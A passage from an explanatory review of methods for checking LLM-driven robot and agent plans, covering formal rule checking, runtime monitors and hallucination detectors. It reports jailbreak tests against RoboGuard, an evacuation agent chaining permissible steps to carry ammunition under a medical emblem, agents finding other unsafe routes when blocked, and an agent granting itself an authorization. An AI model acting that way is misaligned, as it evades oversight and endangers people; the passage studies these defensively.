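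The language-model version drops this penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues note that their reward treats all sensor losses equally, and that testers could add a penalty for unlikely ones. Without it, the search can return a failure that occurs only when three of the planner's four types of sensor reading disappear at once, even if that almost never happens.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about software in general, that a counterexample proves failure is possible but not that the failure rate is too high. As with household requests that the scene cannot support, the overall rate depends on how often each condition occurs. A planner might make a bad decision once in 1,000 with an intact prompt and 40% of the time without speed readings. If the readings are missing for one decision in 1,000, the overall rate is about 1.4 in 1,000, whereas weighting the two conditions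 equally would give about 20%.

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous settings and still estimate the overall failure rate correctly. If setting x occurs with probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, testers weight each failure in that setting by p(x)/q(x). In the example, they could run half the trials without speed readings and weight each failure there by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Testers need a realistic p(x) for every setting, which has to come from records of how often sensors fail and how prompts vary in use.

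## Checking plans against formal rules

Even with an accurate failure rate, a robot's owner can't tell whether the next plan is one of the bad ones. A formal check shows only whether that plan breaks a written rule, but it does so before anything moves. The check itself is exact, but the rules and the description of the world it uses may be wrong, because a language model often writes one or both.

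### Translating, checking and repairing

Most systems of this kind run the same loop:

1. A language model translates the request and the safety rules into formulas.
2. The planner proposes a plan.
3. A program checks the plan against the formulas.
4. If the plan breaks a rule, the program reports the violation to the planner, which tries again.
5. The loop stops when a plan passes or the planner runs out of attempts.

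Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, work through an example in which a driver starts in city A and has to reach F and G. The roads are A–B, A–E, E–D, B–C, B–F and F–G, and the driver must visit C and D before going to G. A language model turned this last rule into temporal logic:

G(¬g U (c ∧ d))

The capital G is the operator "always", and c, d and g mean that the driver has already been to cities C, D and G. After a person had approved the formula, a program converted it into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan one move at a time. This automaton waits until c and d are both true, and reports a violation if g becomes true first. The planner's first attempt failed on the last move:

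| Move | Been to C | Been to D | Been to G | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | No | No | No | Continue |
| B → C | Yes | No | No | Continue |
| C → B | Yes | No | No | Continue |
| B → F | Yes | No | No | Continue |
| F → G | Yes | No | Yes | Violation |

SafePilot sent the plan back with the rule that the plan had broken. The next plan, A → B → C → B → A → E → D → E → A → B → F → G, passed. It takes 11 moves. Visiting D first would have taken only nine, but the rules did not require a short route.

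A solver checks conditions on single moves, such as whether a road exists. It is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In a second example, a robot arm had to rearrange six blocks, and the planner tried to put block 5 on block 3, which still had block 2 on it. The solver's report identified the faulty step, and the next plan moved block 2 out of the way first.

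Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 block problems with 5 to 13 blocks and 50 route problems with 7 to 15 cities, using GPT-4o and, for the blocks, also GPT-3.5 Turbo. The planner had up to 20 attempts. Its first plan rarely worked, and almost never did with many blocks. Letting it retry after being told only that a plan was invalid solved more of the block problems, and explaining the violation solved still more. The full system, which also splits a task into parts when the model's token probabilities suggest low confidence, did best. It still solved fewer problems as the number of blocks grew. The guarantee covers only the plans that the system returns, and it may return none.

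These results show that feedback helps a language model, but not that the loop is the best way to solve such problems. Once someone has formalized the actions for the checker, a classical planner could use the same rules to find a plan directly, as in LLM+P. The loop makes more sense when a task is only partly formalized.

Dai and colleagues measured how much feedback helps newer models. Their seven scenes have four missions each and include trucks, drones, rescue equipment and household robots. They ran every mission five times per model and setup, and counted a run as successful only if the result met the original request. The table shows the success rates in percent.

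| Model | Full system | Told only that an error occurred | No replanning after failure | No early check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 63.6 | 54.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 81.4 | 58.6 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 73.6 |

Explaining why a plan failed raised the success rate by 11 to 24 percentage points compared with only reporting the failure. Before any program computes movements, the early check looks for contradictions between the task order and the formulas. It labels each formula true, false or unknown and sends back only the false ones, so it never rejects a consistent plan but can miss an inconsistent one. The check clearly helped GPT-5, but with 140 runs per setup, the other two models' gains of about 3 points could be due to chance. Successful runs of the full system with GPT-5 took over five minutes on average, which is acceptable for dispatching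 trucks but far too slow for steering them.

### Variations on the loop

SafePilot relies on an expert to approve the formulas, whereas *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gives that job to the user. The system translates each formula back into plain English, and the user confirms it or asks for another translation. A slider sets how strictly the system enforces each rule. The system checks softer rules only some of the time, and breaking one leads to a warning instead of a rejection. A model checker then examines every state the plan passes through for violations. The planner gets three attempts before the user has to adjust something.

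Twelve people used VeriPlan for tasks such as escorting patients and cooking for a dinner party. They rated the full system significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than a version without the rule review. Five of them gave up on that version after at most two attempts, because it had mistranslated their rules and they couldn't correct the translations. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how many plans were correct. The sliders also carry a risk, because four participants did not understand what the percentages did, and one set the rule that nobody may travel without an escort to 70%.

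*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to review the plan's logic. The model compares each action with its neighbors, then keeps it, moves it, removes it or adds a missing step. With Claude as the reviewer, ordering errors in household plans written by a very small model fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but each plan was still missing about ten actions. The ordering measure is harsh because it compares the plan with one reference plan position by position, so a single extra step at the start can make every later step count as wrong.

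VerifyLLM also translates the task into temporal logic, but the translation adds little. Without it, there were 9.8 ordering errors per plan. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the language model's judgment, which may catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for but can't guarantee anything.

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe, generates rules for the robot's current surroundings. A designer supplies general rules such as "do not physically harm anyone". A separate language model applies them to a map of nearby objects and places, and writes formulas such as

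G(¬goto(person_1))

This model never reads the user's request, so a manipulative request can't make it drop a rule. The researchers tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In simulation, a GPT-4o planner carried out 92.3% of the harmful requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and it still completed all the safe tasks. The 2.3% rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state.

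### Checking one action at a time

Many agents have no complete plan to check, because they choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example why judging each action separately is not enough. An agent that organizes medical evacuations requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible on its own, but the free text of the amended list mentions ammunition, so the aircraft would be carrying it under a medical emblem.

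Their system intercepts every call that the agent makes to a tool and applies it to a shadow copy of the world model. Three monitors then inspect the copy:

- The space monitor checks where things are and what they can reach.
- The time monitor checks whether required steps, such as a clearance, happened early enough.
- The meaning monitor checks what texts contain.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The "presumably" verdicts come from fallible tests, such as searching a text for certain words. The system commits the change to the actual world model only if the worst verdict is acceptable. Otherwise it undoes the change on the copy and tells the agent why. A rule can also have a condition that activates it. For example, the ammunition rule applies only once the aircraft is beyond the front line, so the system doesn't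 refuse lawful crossings.

Kekatos and colleagues tried nine forbidden sequences of calls on the evacuation agent:

| Monitors in use | Forbidden sequences that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Any one of the three | 78 |
| Any two of the three | 33–56 |
| All three, blocking definite violations only | 11 |
| All three, blocking presumed violations too | 0 |

None of these setups blocked any of the nine harmless sequences. A simpler guard that checked each call without memory let through 67% of the forbidden sequences and blocked 33% of the harmless ones.

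None of the nine forbidden sequences succeeded, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as high as 30%. Another 400 sequences produced no misses or false alarms, but they were random variations on the same designs, and the researchers had written both the attacks and the rules. The results are good evidence that the three monitors catch different things, but much weaker evidence about attacks that someone else might invent.

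The system also has to let the agent do its job. In 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner that knew none of the rules had to deliver a casualty's record. Without the monitors, it delivered every record but broke a rule in 77% of the missions. With them, it broke no rules and delivered 85% of the records. The monitors intervened in 308 missions, and 80.5% of those still ended in a permitted delivery. In the other 60, no permitted destination was within reach. Checking a call took about five microseconds on average.

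Results elsewhere have been much worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cites one in which agents carried out transactions for customers. Although 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. One likely reason for the difference is that the scripted planner always read the explanation for a refusal and tried the next sensible option, which language models do less dependably. Xu and colleagues also point out that approving steps one by one can lead an agent into a position from which it can't reach the goal, which is why SafePilot has the planner rewrite the whole plan.

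Kekatos and colleagues also looked for ways around their monitors. Three tools could place a record somewhere without triggering the space check, and the agent could grant itself an authorization it was supposed to get from someone else. The researchers fixed both problems, neither of which was an error in the rules. A robot has the same weakness if its planner can use both "place" and "drop" commands but its checker inspects only "place".

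### From a passed check to a safe plan

A passed check proves that a plan satisfies certain formulas in a certain model of the world. Concluding that the plan is safe requires three more premises:

1. The formulas match what people meant.
2. The model of the world is accurate in the respects that matter.
3. The formulas rule out every relevant hazard.

Ravichandran and colleagues promise a safe plan only "as determined by the safety specifications". Hallucination and prompt sensitivity can undermine each premise of that guarantee, and the checker will not detect it.

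### When a formula has the wrong meaning

Language models have often mistranslated rules. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system built to translate English into temporal logic. On a difficult test, 93.7% of its formulas were grammatical, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended one. GPT-4o reached 14.7% with five worked examples in the prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%. Dantas and colleagues report that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, were correct on one benchmark. Newer models probably do much better.

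Automatic sanity checks catch few of these errors. In the NeuroNL2LTL test, 86.2% of the formulas were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true. At most a third of those had the right meaning.

Published examples show how easily a plausible formula goes wrong. For the task "Heat water, add tea, serve", VerifyLLM's formula is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

The formula for making tea requires three actions but no particular order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would pass. VeriPlan's template for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. requires a party at that time or later, so a party on Friday would satisfy it. The reasoning generated by RoboGuard's model included a requirement that the robot leave a doorway immediately, but the formula requires only that the robot later take some action other than going to the doorway. It could do that by inspecting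 an object while still standing there.

Little evidence exists on how translations change under paraphrase. *LTLGuard* (2026), which uses small language models, tests whether rewordings of a requirement produce the same formula. They mostly did, even without the system's added safeguards. But in one of the two groups of requirements, the model without those safeguards was fairly consistent even though all its translations were wrong. Agreement across paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a formula is right. A better test needs a known correct formula for every wording. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) builds such a test by starting from formulas, turning them into literal English with fixed templates, and pairing each formula with several paraphrases.

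Another safeguard is to translate the formula back into natural language and compare it with the original instruction. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a language model scores the match from 0 to 100 on logical structure, order, time limits and overall meaning. This could catch a deadline that is missing from the formula. But events remain placeholders such as prop_1 throughout, so the comparison can't reveal that prop_1 is connected to the wrong sensor.

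### When repair changes the request

The two-truck mission of Dai and colleagues, with its crossing routes and 20-second deadline, shows how a correct request can get lost during repair. In the full mission, an arm also unloads the trucks after both have arrived. In the worked example, the model needed four plans:

1. The arm began unloading while the trucks were still driving. The early check rejected this.
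2. Both trucks took the direct route and reached the crossing at the same moment.
3. One truck took a detour of about 37 meters, which at 1 meter per second missed the deadline.
4. Each truck drove 20 meters along two sides of a square, and they stayed about 7 meters apart.

The fourth plan passed, with no time to spare, and met all of the user's requests. In other runs, the model responded to the collision report by sending the trucks one after the other. These plans were safe and executable and satisfied every formula, but they no longer met the request to drive in parallel.

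The plan should have failed the original deadline, because the two direct trips take about 28 seconds in sequence. It could pass only if the deadline was missing from the formulas or the model had changed it. Either is possible in this design, because the same model writes the plan and the formulas and can revise both after a failure. If a system freezes the approved formulas before planning starts, as SafePilot does, the model cannot revise them after a failure.

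Such losses were uncommon. With GPT-5, 128 of the 140 runs produced a plan that passed, and 123 of those plans met the original mission. Of the five that did not, four came from a household scene with a spill to clean up and breakfast to deliver, and none came from the truck scene.

Repeated attempts make gaps in a specification more costly. Suppose that each attempt has a probability r of being right and a probability w of being wrong but passing anyway. If attempts are independent, the share of accepted plans that are wrong is

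w / (r + w)

If each attempt has a 10% chance (r) of producing a correct plan that passes the check and a 2% chance (w) of producing a wrong plan that passes, one accepted plan in six is wrong. The chance of accepting a wrong plan rises from 2% with a single attempt to about 15% with up to 20, because the loop rejects the errors it can detect and retries until a plan passes. Good feedback makes correct plans more likely, but it can also steer the planner toward errors the formulas don't cover.

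### When the world model is wrong

If a plan includes a dishwasher that isn't there, a checker with its own object list will reject the plan. But the plan can pass if the planner and the checker both use a scene description from the same vision-language model, and that model hallucinated the dishwasher.

Missing objects are more dangerous, because a rule about a person has no effect if the world model contains no person. In one test of RoboGuard on a real robot, a user told the robot to find someone and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no rule against the collision. It generated one as soon as the robot detected a person, and blocked the collision. If the robot had never detected the person, RoboGuard would not have generated the rule. The monitors of Kekatos and colleagues treat any spatial statement about an object without a location as false. That default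 is sensible for a record that doesn't exist yet, but would be a poor one for a child the camera has missed.

Rule checking also depends on wording. A rule against touching the "stove" has no effect if the scene description lists a "hot plate" and the checker matches names exactly. Detectors that compare claims with physical measurements can find some errors in the world model, but a rule checker does not test the model.

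### Hazards that no rule covers

The robot that turned on a shower instead of a washing machine would have passed any check that had no rule about water, and the knife in the toy box would have passed unless a rule prohibited it. Generating rules on the spot reduces the problem, but the language model that writes them can also miss a hazard. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped RoboGuard's model from reasoning step by step, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% at a higher temperature. In one example, the model omitted the rule about the person and banned the robot from the doorway altogether.

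Rewording can also prevent an existing rule from detecting a hazard. The meaning monitor in the evacuation example searches for words on a fixed list, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases. A cargo list that described the ammunition in other words would pass the check.

### What narrow rules still guarantee

Defenders of formal checking can accept all of this and reply that a rule doesn't have to make a plan safe in every respect to be worth having. Take a rule that the arm must move slowly whenever a pressure mat senses a person:

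G(person_on_mat → speed ≤ 0.25 m/s)

Enforcing the rule requires a working mat, a speed sensor and a controller that can slow the arm. Enforcement doesn't depend on whether the planner's output treats the room as empty, or on how the owner phrased the request. A narrower rule depends on fewer assumptions about the world. The scripted planner in the evacuation tests had no information about the rules, but it broke none of them while the monitors were active.

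I find no good answer to this reply as far as it goes.

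## Detecting false claims at run time by agreement and by physics

Unlike the pressure-mat rule, most rules depend on claims about the surroundings, such as "the drawer is open" or "the voltage is 1.04", and a rule checker assumes these claims are true. While the system is running, a false claim may show up as a disagreement with other answers from the same model or similar ones, or with measurements and the laws of physics.

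### Asking the same question several times

When a planner hallucinates a detail, its input doesn't determine what that detail should be, so the next answer may contain a different one. The simplest detector therefore samples several answers and checks whether they match. Comparing the text directly can miss matches, because "the milk is in the fridge" and "you'll find the milk in the refrigerator" mean the same thing in different words.

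Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers and having a language model group those that imply each other. They then computed entropy over the groups instead of the sentences:

SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If nine answers put the milk in the fridge and one puts it on the counter, the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the answers split evenly between the two places, it is 0.69. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

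Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. The entropy score in the highway stress tests had the same limitation.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how often a model's answer is correct when most of its samples agree, using 50 samples per question from several OpenAI models on hard multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all questions. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, was about as accurate overall, but its samples agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from their position in the list. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the questions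 were chosen to be hard, so the 48% error rate is not an estimate for a current kitchen planner. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a plan is correct because all of a planner's samples agree on it.

### Comparing predicted outcomes

Plans need a different comparison, because several different actions can all be good. In Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, a model proposed several responses to a cyberattack, predicted how long recovery would take after each one, and selected the response with the shortest predicted time. The 2026 framework by Hammar and colleagues can also reject every candidate if the predictions disagree too much. Its measure of consistency is

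λ = exp(−(β/N) · Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

where N is the number of candidate actions, Tᵢ is the predicted time remaining after action i, T̄ is the average prediction, and β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. With β = 0.9, predictions of 10, 12 and 11 give λ = 0.55, while 5, 60 and 120 give practically zero.

If λ exceeds a threshold γ, the system takes the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and collects feedback on that action from an expert or a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network). It adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model proposes new candidates.

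With the experiments' settings of β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, all three predictions have to be identical if the model predicts whole numbers of steps. Predictions of 10, 10 and 11, for example, give λ = 0.82 and would lead to abstention. The measure also penalizes real differences in quality between actions. One excellent action that leaves 5 steps and two mediocre ones that leave 9 give λ = 0.04, even if all three predictions are right. Three useless actions would pass if the model predicted the same benefit from each.

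Hammar and colleagues prove that the threshold γ can be set so that the chance of accepting a hallucinated action is at most κ, the acceptable risk. They collect n sets of candidates in which the system's chosen action is known to be a hallucination, sort their consistency values from lowest to highest, and use the value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉ as γ. With n = 100 and κ = 5%, this is the 96th value. A new hallucinated case from the same distribution is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps below, between and above the 100 sorted values. Five of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of acceptance is 5/101, just under 5%.

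The guarantee limits how many hallucinated actions pass, but not how many good actions the system rejects or what share of the accepted actions are hallucinated. It also covers only one round, and the system keeps trying. Suppose the task is impossible, like doing laundry without a washing machine, so every candidate is a hallucination under the paper's definition. If each round independently has a 5% chance of accepting one, the chance of accepting at least one in ten rounds is about 40%. Feedback makes the problem harder to analyze, because candidates written after feedback no longer come from the distribution used to set the threshold.

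In a second proof, Hammar and colleagues show that the loop eventually settles on consistent candidates if the model picks each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one, given the information so far. There is little reason to expect a language model to do this, and they assume it only for the theoretical analysis.

They tested the framework on 25 recorded incidents with a specially trained 14-billion-parameter model. Recovery took 12.0 actions on average, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. Switching off abstention raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 6%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The feedback was a written explanation of why the proposed action would or would not work, which an operator may not be able to supply during an attack.

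### Setting an alarm threshold with conformal calibration

A detector usually produces a score and needs a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold by comparing each new score with the scores of outputs known to be correct.

Suppose that a higher score means a more suspicious output, and that an engineer has scored 99 correct outputs. A new output arrives, and 3 of the 99 scores are at least as high as its own. Its conformal p-value is

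p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1) = (1 + 3) / 100 = 0.04

The detector raises an alarm when p is no larger than a chosen level α. At α = 0.05, it flags this output.

To see why this limits false alarms, suppose that the new output is in fact correct. There are then 100 correct outputs, and if nothing sets the new one apart, it is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, or any other rank. Its p-value is its rank divided by 100. It triggers an alarm only from one of the top five ranks, which has a probability of 5/100. In general,

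P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

for any correct output. Tied scores can only make p larger and alarms rarer. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

Conformal calibration limits false alarms even when the score is poor, but the detection rate depends on how well the score separates faults from normal operation. A detector that assigned random scores would still meet the false-alarm guarantee, and at α = 0.05 it would catch about 5% of the faults.

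The size of the calibration set matters too. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 correct examples. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a set whose scores are low by chance, which tends to make the p-values of all later outputs too small. At α = 0.05, the actual long-run false-alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for sets of 99 examples and about 0.7 points for sets of 999.

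The assumption that nothing sets the new output apart is called exchangeability, and formally it means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The assumption fails if the engineer calibrates in summer and the system runs in winter, if someone updates the planner, or if the robot moves to a new house. It can also fail during a fault, because one false claim can make the true claims around it look suspicious.

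Hammar and colleagues apply the same ranking argument to hallucinated outputs and so limit missed detections. This is often the more useful limit, but it requires a representative sample of future hallucinations. Correct outputs are much easier to collect because ordinary operation produces them continually.

### Three agents in a chain

Bahi and Masrur combined conformal calibration with physical checks in GridAnchor. They tested it mainly on a simulated rural power grid with about 100 buses, the connection points where power enters or leaves. Every 15 minutes, three agents run in sequence:

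1. A forecaster states the load and the available renewable power at every bus.
2. An estimator reads the forecast and the meters, and states the voltage at every bus. Only 16 buses have voltage meters.
3. A dispatcher reads both messages and sets the battery power and the curtailment of renewables in each of six zones. It also states the highest voltage and the total curtailment that it expects to result.

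Each number arrives without any indication of how uncertain it is, and the next agent uses it as if it were a measurement.

The dispatcher is a language model only in a narrow sense. It has 0.83 million parameters and a vocabulary of 31 symbols, mainly digits, signs and field labels. Bahi and Masrur trained it from scratch to imitate an optimizing controller. It cannot read an English sentence, so the study provides no evidence about prompt sensitivity. A large general-purpose model may also hallucinate differently.

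Natural hallucinations were too rare for training a detector, so the researchers inserted false claims on purpose. Their eight types include:

- a confabulated value, drawn at random from the values seen in training
- a slip of unit or scale
- a reversed sign, so that a battery charges instead of discharging
- a stale replay, in which an agent repeats an old message
- a swap of the values of two buses or zones
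- a slow drift away from the correct value
- an unfaithful rationale, in which the dispatcher's stated voltage or curtailment contradicts its own action

The next agents in the chain read the corrupted message, so an error in one agent can spread to the others without being scripted. When nothing was inserted, the dispatcher sent a hallucinated message in 0.38% of steps, and forecast errors earlier in the chain caused 37% of those messages.

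Errors propagated from the forecaster and the estimator were less dangerous than the dispatcher's own. Of 257 errors inserted into those two agents, only 3 led to an unsafe action. In the worst incident, a unit or scale error by the dispatcher pushed seven buses above the upper voltage limit of 1.05 per unit, with a peak of 1.067. No meter was faulty, and none of the agents reported a problem.

### Comparing claims with physics

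GridAnchor looks for such errors using residuals, which are differences between two numbers that should match. At each bus with a meter, it compares the estimator's voltage with the meter reading. At every bus, it also compares the estimator's voltage with one calculated from the forecaster's loads, using a simplified model of how power flows affect voltages.

Another residual uses the balance of power in the whole grid. Suppose the forecaster states a total load of 9 megawatts and renewable output of 6 megawatts, losses are 0.1 megawatts, and the batteries are idle. The substation should be supplying 3.1 megawatts. If its meter shows 4.0, the residual is 0.9, and at least one claim is probably wrong, though the residual doesn't identify which.

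For the dispatcher, the program calculates the consequences of the proposed action and compares them with the stated consequences. Other residuals measure how much a claim has changed since the last accepted claim and how far it departs from the usual pattern across buses.

A small neural network takes all the residuals as input and gives each claim a suspicion score. It also proposes a corrected value for each forecast and voltage estimate, and predicts which agent caused the error. It identified the right agent in 82% of the steps with an inserted error, compared with 65% for a simple rule that picks the first flagged agent in the chain.

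The residuals contribute much of the detection performance. In a single training run, a network that read only the claims and the raw measurements scored 0.773 on the study's main detection measure, compared with 0.875 for the full version.

### Hundreds of claims at once

The agents make about 300 claims at every step. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector would flag about 15 correct claims every quarter of an hour, even on a quiet day. GridAnchor therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged claims that are actually correct. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

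p(i) ≤ q · i / m

where m is the number of claims and q is the chosen limit, here 10%. It then flags the i claims with the smallest p-values. With 300 claims, a single suspicious claim needs a p-value of at most 0.00033, which is possible only with at least 2,999 calibration scores. If ten claims look suspicious together, the tenth smallest p-value only has to be 0.0033 or less.

Bahi and Masrur calibrate six classes of claims separately, because a score that is normal for a load may be abnormal for a voltage. When they pooled the classes, the overall false-alarm rate was exactly the intended 5%, but the rates for individual classes ranged from 0.6% to 26%.

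GridAnchor's calibration held on steps without inserted errors, where it flagged 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96% of the correct claims when set to 1%, 5% and 10%. But at the 5% setting it flagged 16.7% of the correct claims that shared a step with a hallucination, because a false load also distorts the residuals of correct voltages, which are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. On steps with an inserted error, the false discovery rate was also 47%, far above the 10% limit. GridAnchor's alarms are therefore a better guide to whether a message contains a false claim than to which number is false.

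### Asking again and repairing the action

When GridAnchor flags a claim, it works down the chain. It replaces flagged forecasts with the last accepted values and runs the estimator again. If it still flags some of the voltages, it substitutes the network's corrected values. The dispatcher then receives the cleaned-up inputs and answers again. If GridAnchor flags that answer too, a program changes the action as little as possible while keeping the predicted voltages inside the limits:

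minimize (u − u_D)ᵀ W (u − u_D)

subject to v_min + m ≤ v + S·Δp(u) ≤ v_max − m

u_D is the dispatcher's action, u is the repaired one, and W weights the different changes. The estimated voltages are v, the action changes power by Δp(u), and S converts these power changes into voltage changes. The safety margin m allows for errors in the estimate.

Exchangeability can easily fail, as it did when Bahi and Masrur first calibrated the margin m. They used clean voltage estimates and got 0.0017 per unit. But the program repairs actions mostly when something has already gone wrong, and the estimates are worse then. In trial runs, this margin covered only 33% of the errors at repaired steps. Recalibrating on repaired steps gave 0.0067, so the program now aims for a maximum voltage of about 1.043 per unit instead of 1.05. On the test days, the new margin covered 95.6% of the errors, close to the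 intended 95%, but only 84% when the inserted error was in the forecaster or the estimator.

A complete check takes about 9 milliseconds, which is negligible in a 15-minute step.

### Agreement and physics on the same errors

The study ranks detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are faulty, and recall is another name for the detection rate. As a detector becomes less strict and flags more messages, its recall rises and its precision usually falls. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. For example, suppose a detector ranks four messages from most to least suspicious, and the first and third are faulty. Its precision is 1/1 when it reaches the first faulty message and 2/3 when it reaches the second, for an average of 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about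 the share of faulty messages, which was 0.037 here.

The agreement check in the comparison recomputes messages using five separately trained forecasters, five separately trained estimators and five samples from the dispatcher, then flags messages that differ from the recomputed versions. The autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce normal messages, so it reproduces abnormal ones poorly.

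| Detector | All messages | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Dispatch messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement check that knows the tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Agreement check | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Fixed plausibility rules | 0.742 | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.739 |

The results from the test days do not show which of the top detectors is best. The confidence intervals for the differences between GridAnchor and the better agreement check, and between GridAnchor and the autoencoder, both include zero. The differences by agent are more informative. GridAnchor leads on voltages and actions, which physics ties closely to the measurements. An extra forecaster is the better test of a forecast, because the current measurements give little information about the load at one bus.

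A claim counts as a hallucination only if its error exceeds the tolerances. The ordinary agreement check flags any message that has changed, even if the change is harmless. GridAnchor learned the tolerances from its training labels, and once the agreement check had the same information, it performed better overall than GridAnchor.

Bahi and Masrur then let the agents run the simulated grid for 16 days, with about 126 inserted errors in 1,536 steps. Every protected system in the table except the repair-only filter used the same procedure for asking again and repairing.

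| Protection | Bus-steps outside the voltage limits (%) | Hallucinated actions carried out | Renewable energy curtailed (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Power-flow simulation | 0.0002 | 0 | 32.2 |
| Standard test for bad grid data | 0.0002 | 0 | 32.2 |
| Agreement check | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 40.1 |
| Repair of every action, no detector | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
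| Expert controller that knows the true state | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |

A bus-step is one bus during one 15-minute step, so 0.0700% is about 100 violations per run. GridAnchor prevented all of them, but the simulation and the standard test each averaged less than one violation per run, and 16 days were too few to show a significant difference. This suggests that asking again and repairing matter more for safety than the choice among good detectors. The filter that repairs every action also prevented all violations, but it wasted about 50% more renewable energy than GridAnchor because it cannot distinguish the dispatcher's correct actions from its wrong ones.

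### Errors that neither kind of evidence reveals

The forecaster's own errors were much harder to catch than the inserted ones. Without any tampering, 0.46% of its load claims were off by more than the tolerance. GridAnchor flagged 26.9% of these errors. The agreement check flagged 19.4%, even though it had scored 0.986 on inserted forecast errors.

Much of this gap comes from how the experiment inserts errors. It changes one forecaster's message and leaves the five comparison forecasters untouched, so the altered number stands out. When the forecaster goes wrong by itself, the comparison forecasters tend to make the same mistake because they learned from the same data. Testing with inserted errors therefore makes agreement look like a better detector than it would be in use. When Bahi and Masrur also counted natural hallucinations, GridAnchor's score fell from 0.846 to 0.457 and the autoencoder's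 from 0.837 to 0.489.

Checking claims against physics also misses these errors, because they are smaller than the noise in the substation meter. The 96 loads on the grid have a combined peak of 10.6 megawatts, or about 110 kilowatts each. If a load's rating is close to its peak, an error just beyond the 10% tolerance is about 11 kilowatts. The substation meter has noise of 0.5%, which is 25 kilowatts when it reads 5 megawatts. Most buses have no meter of their own.

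Bahi and Masrur suggest combining physical residuals with an agreement check. Together, the two detectors would catch at most 46% of natural load errors, even if they never flagged the same error. They probably overlap, so the real figure is lower.

Stale messages are a better case for combining the two checks. An old but coherent message satisfies the physics nearly as well as a current one, and GridAnchor scored only 0.22 on stale replays. The agreement check scored above 0.93 on every type of inserted error, because a recomputed message doesn't share the delay. On slow drifts, GridAnchor scored between 0.12 and 0.90 depending on the training run. It flagged all 18 unfaithful statements about curtailment that the dispatcher made without any inserted error, since checking them takes little more than multiplication and addition.

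An obvious remedy for shared errors is a second model from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

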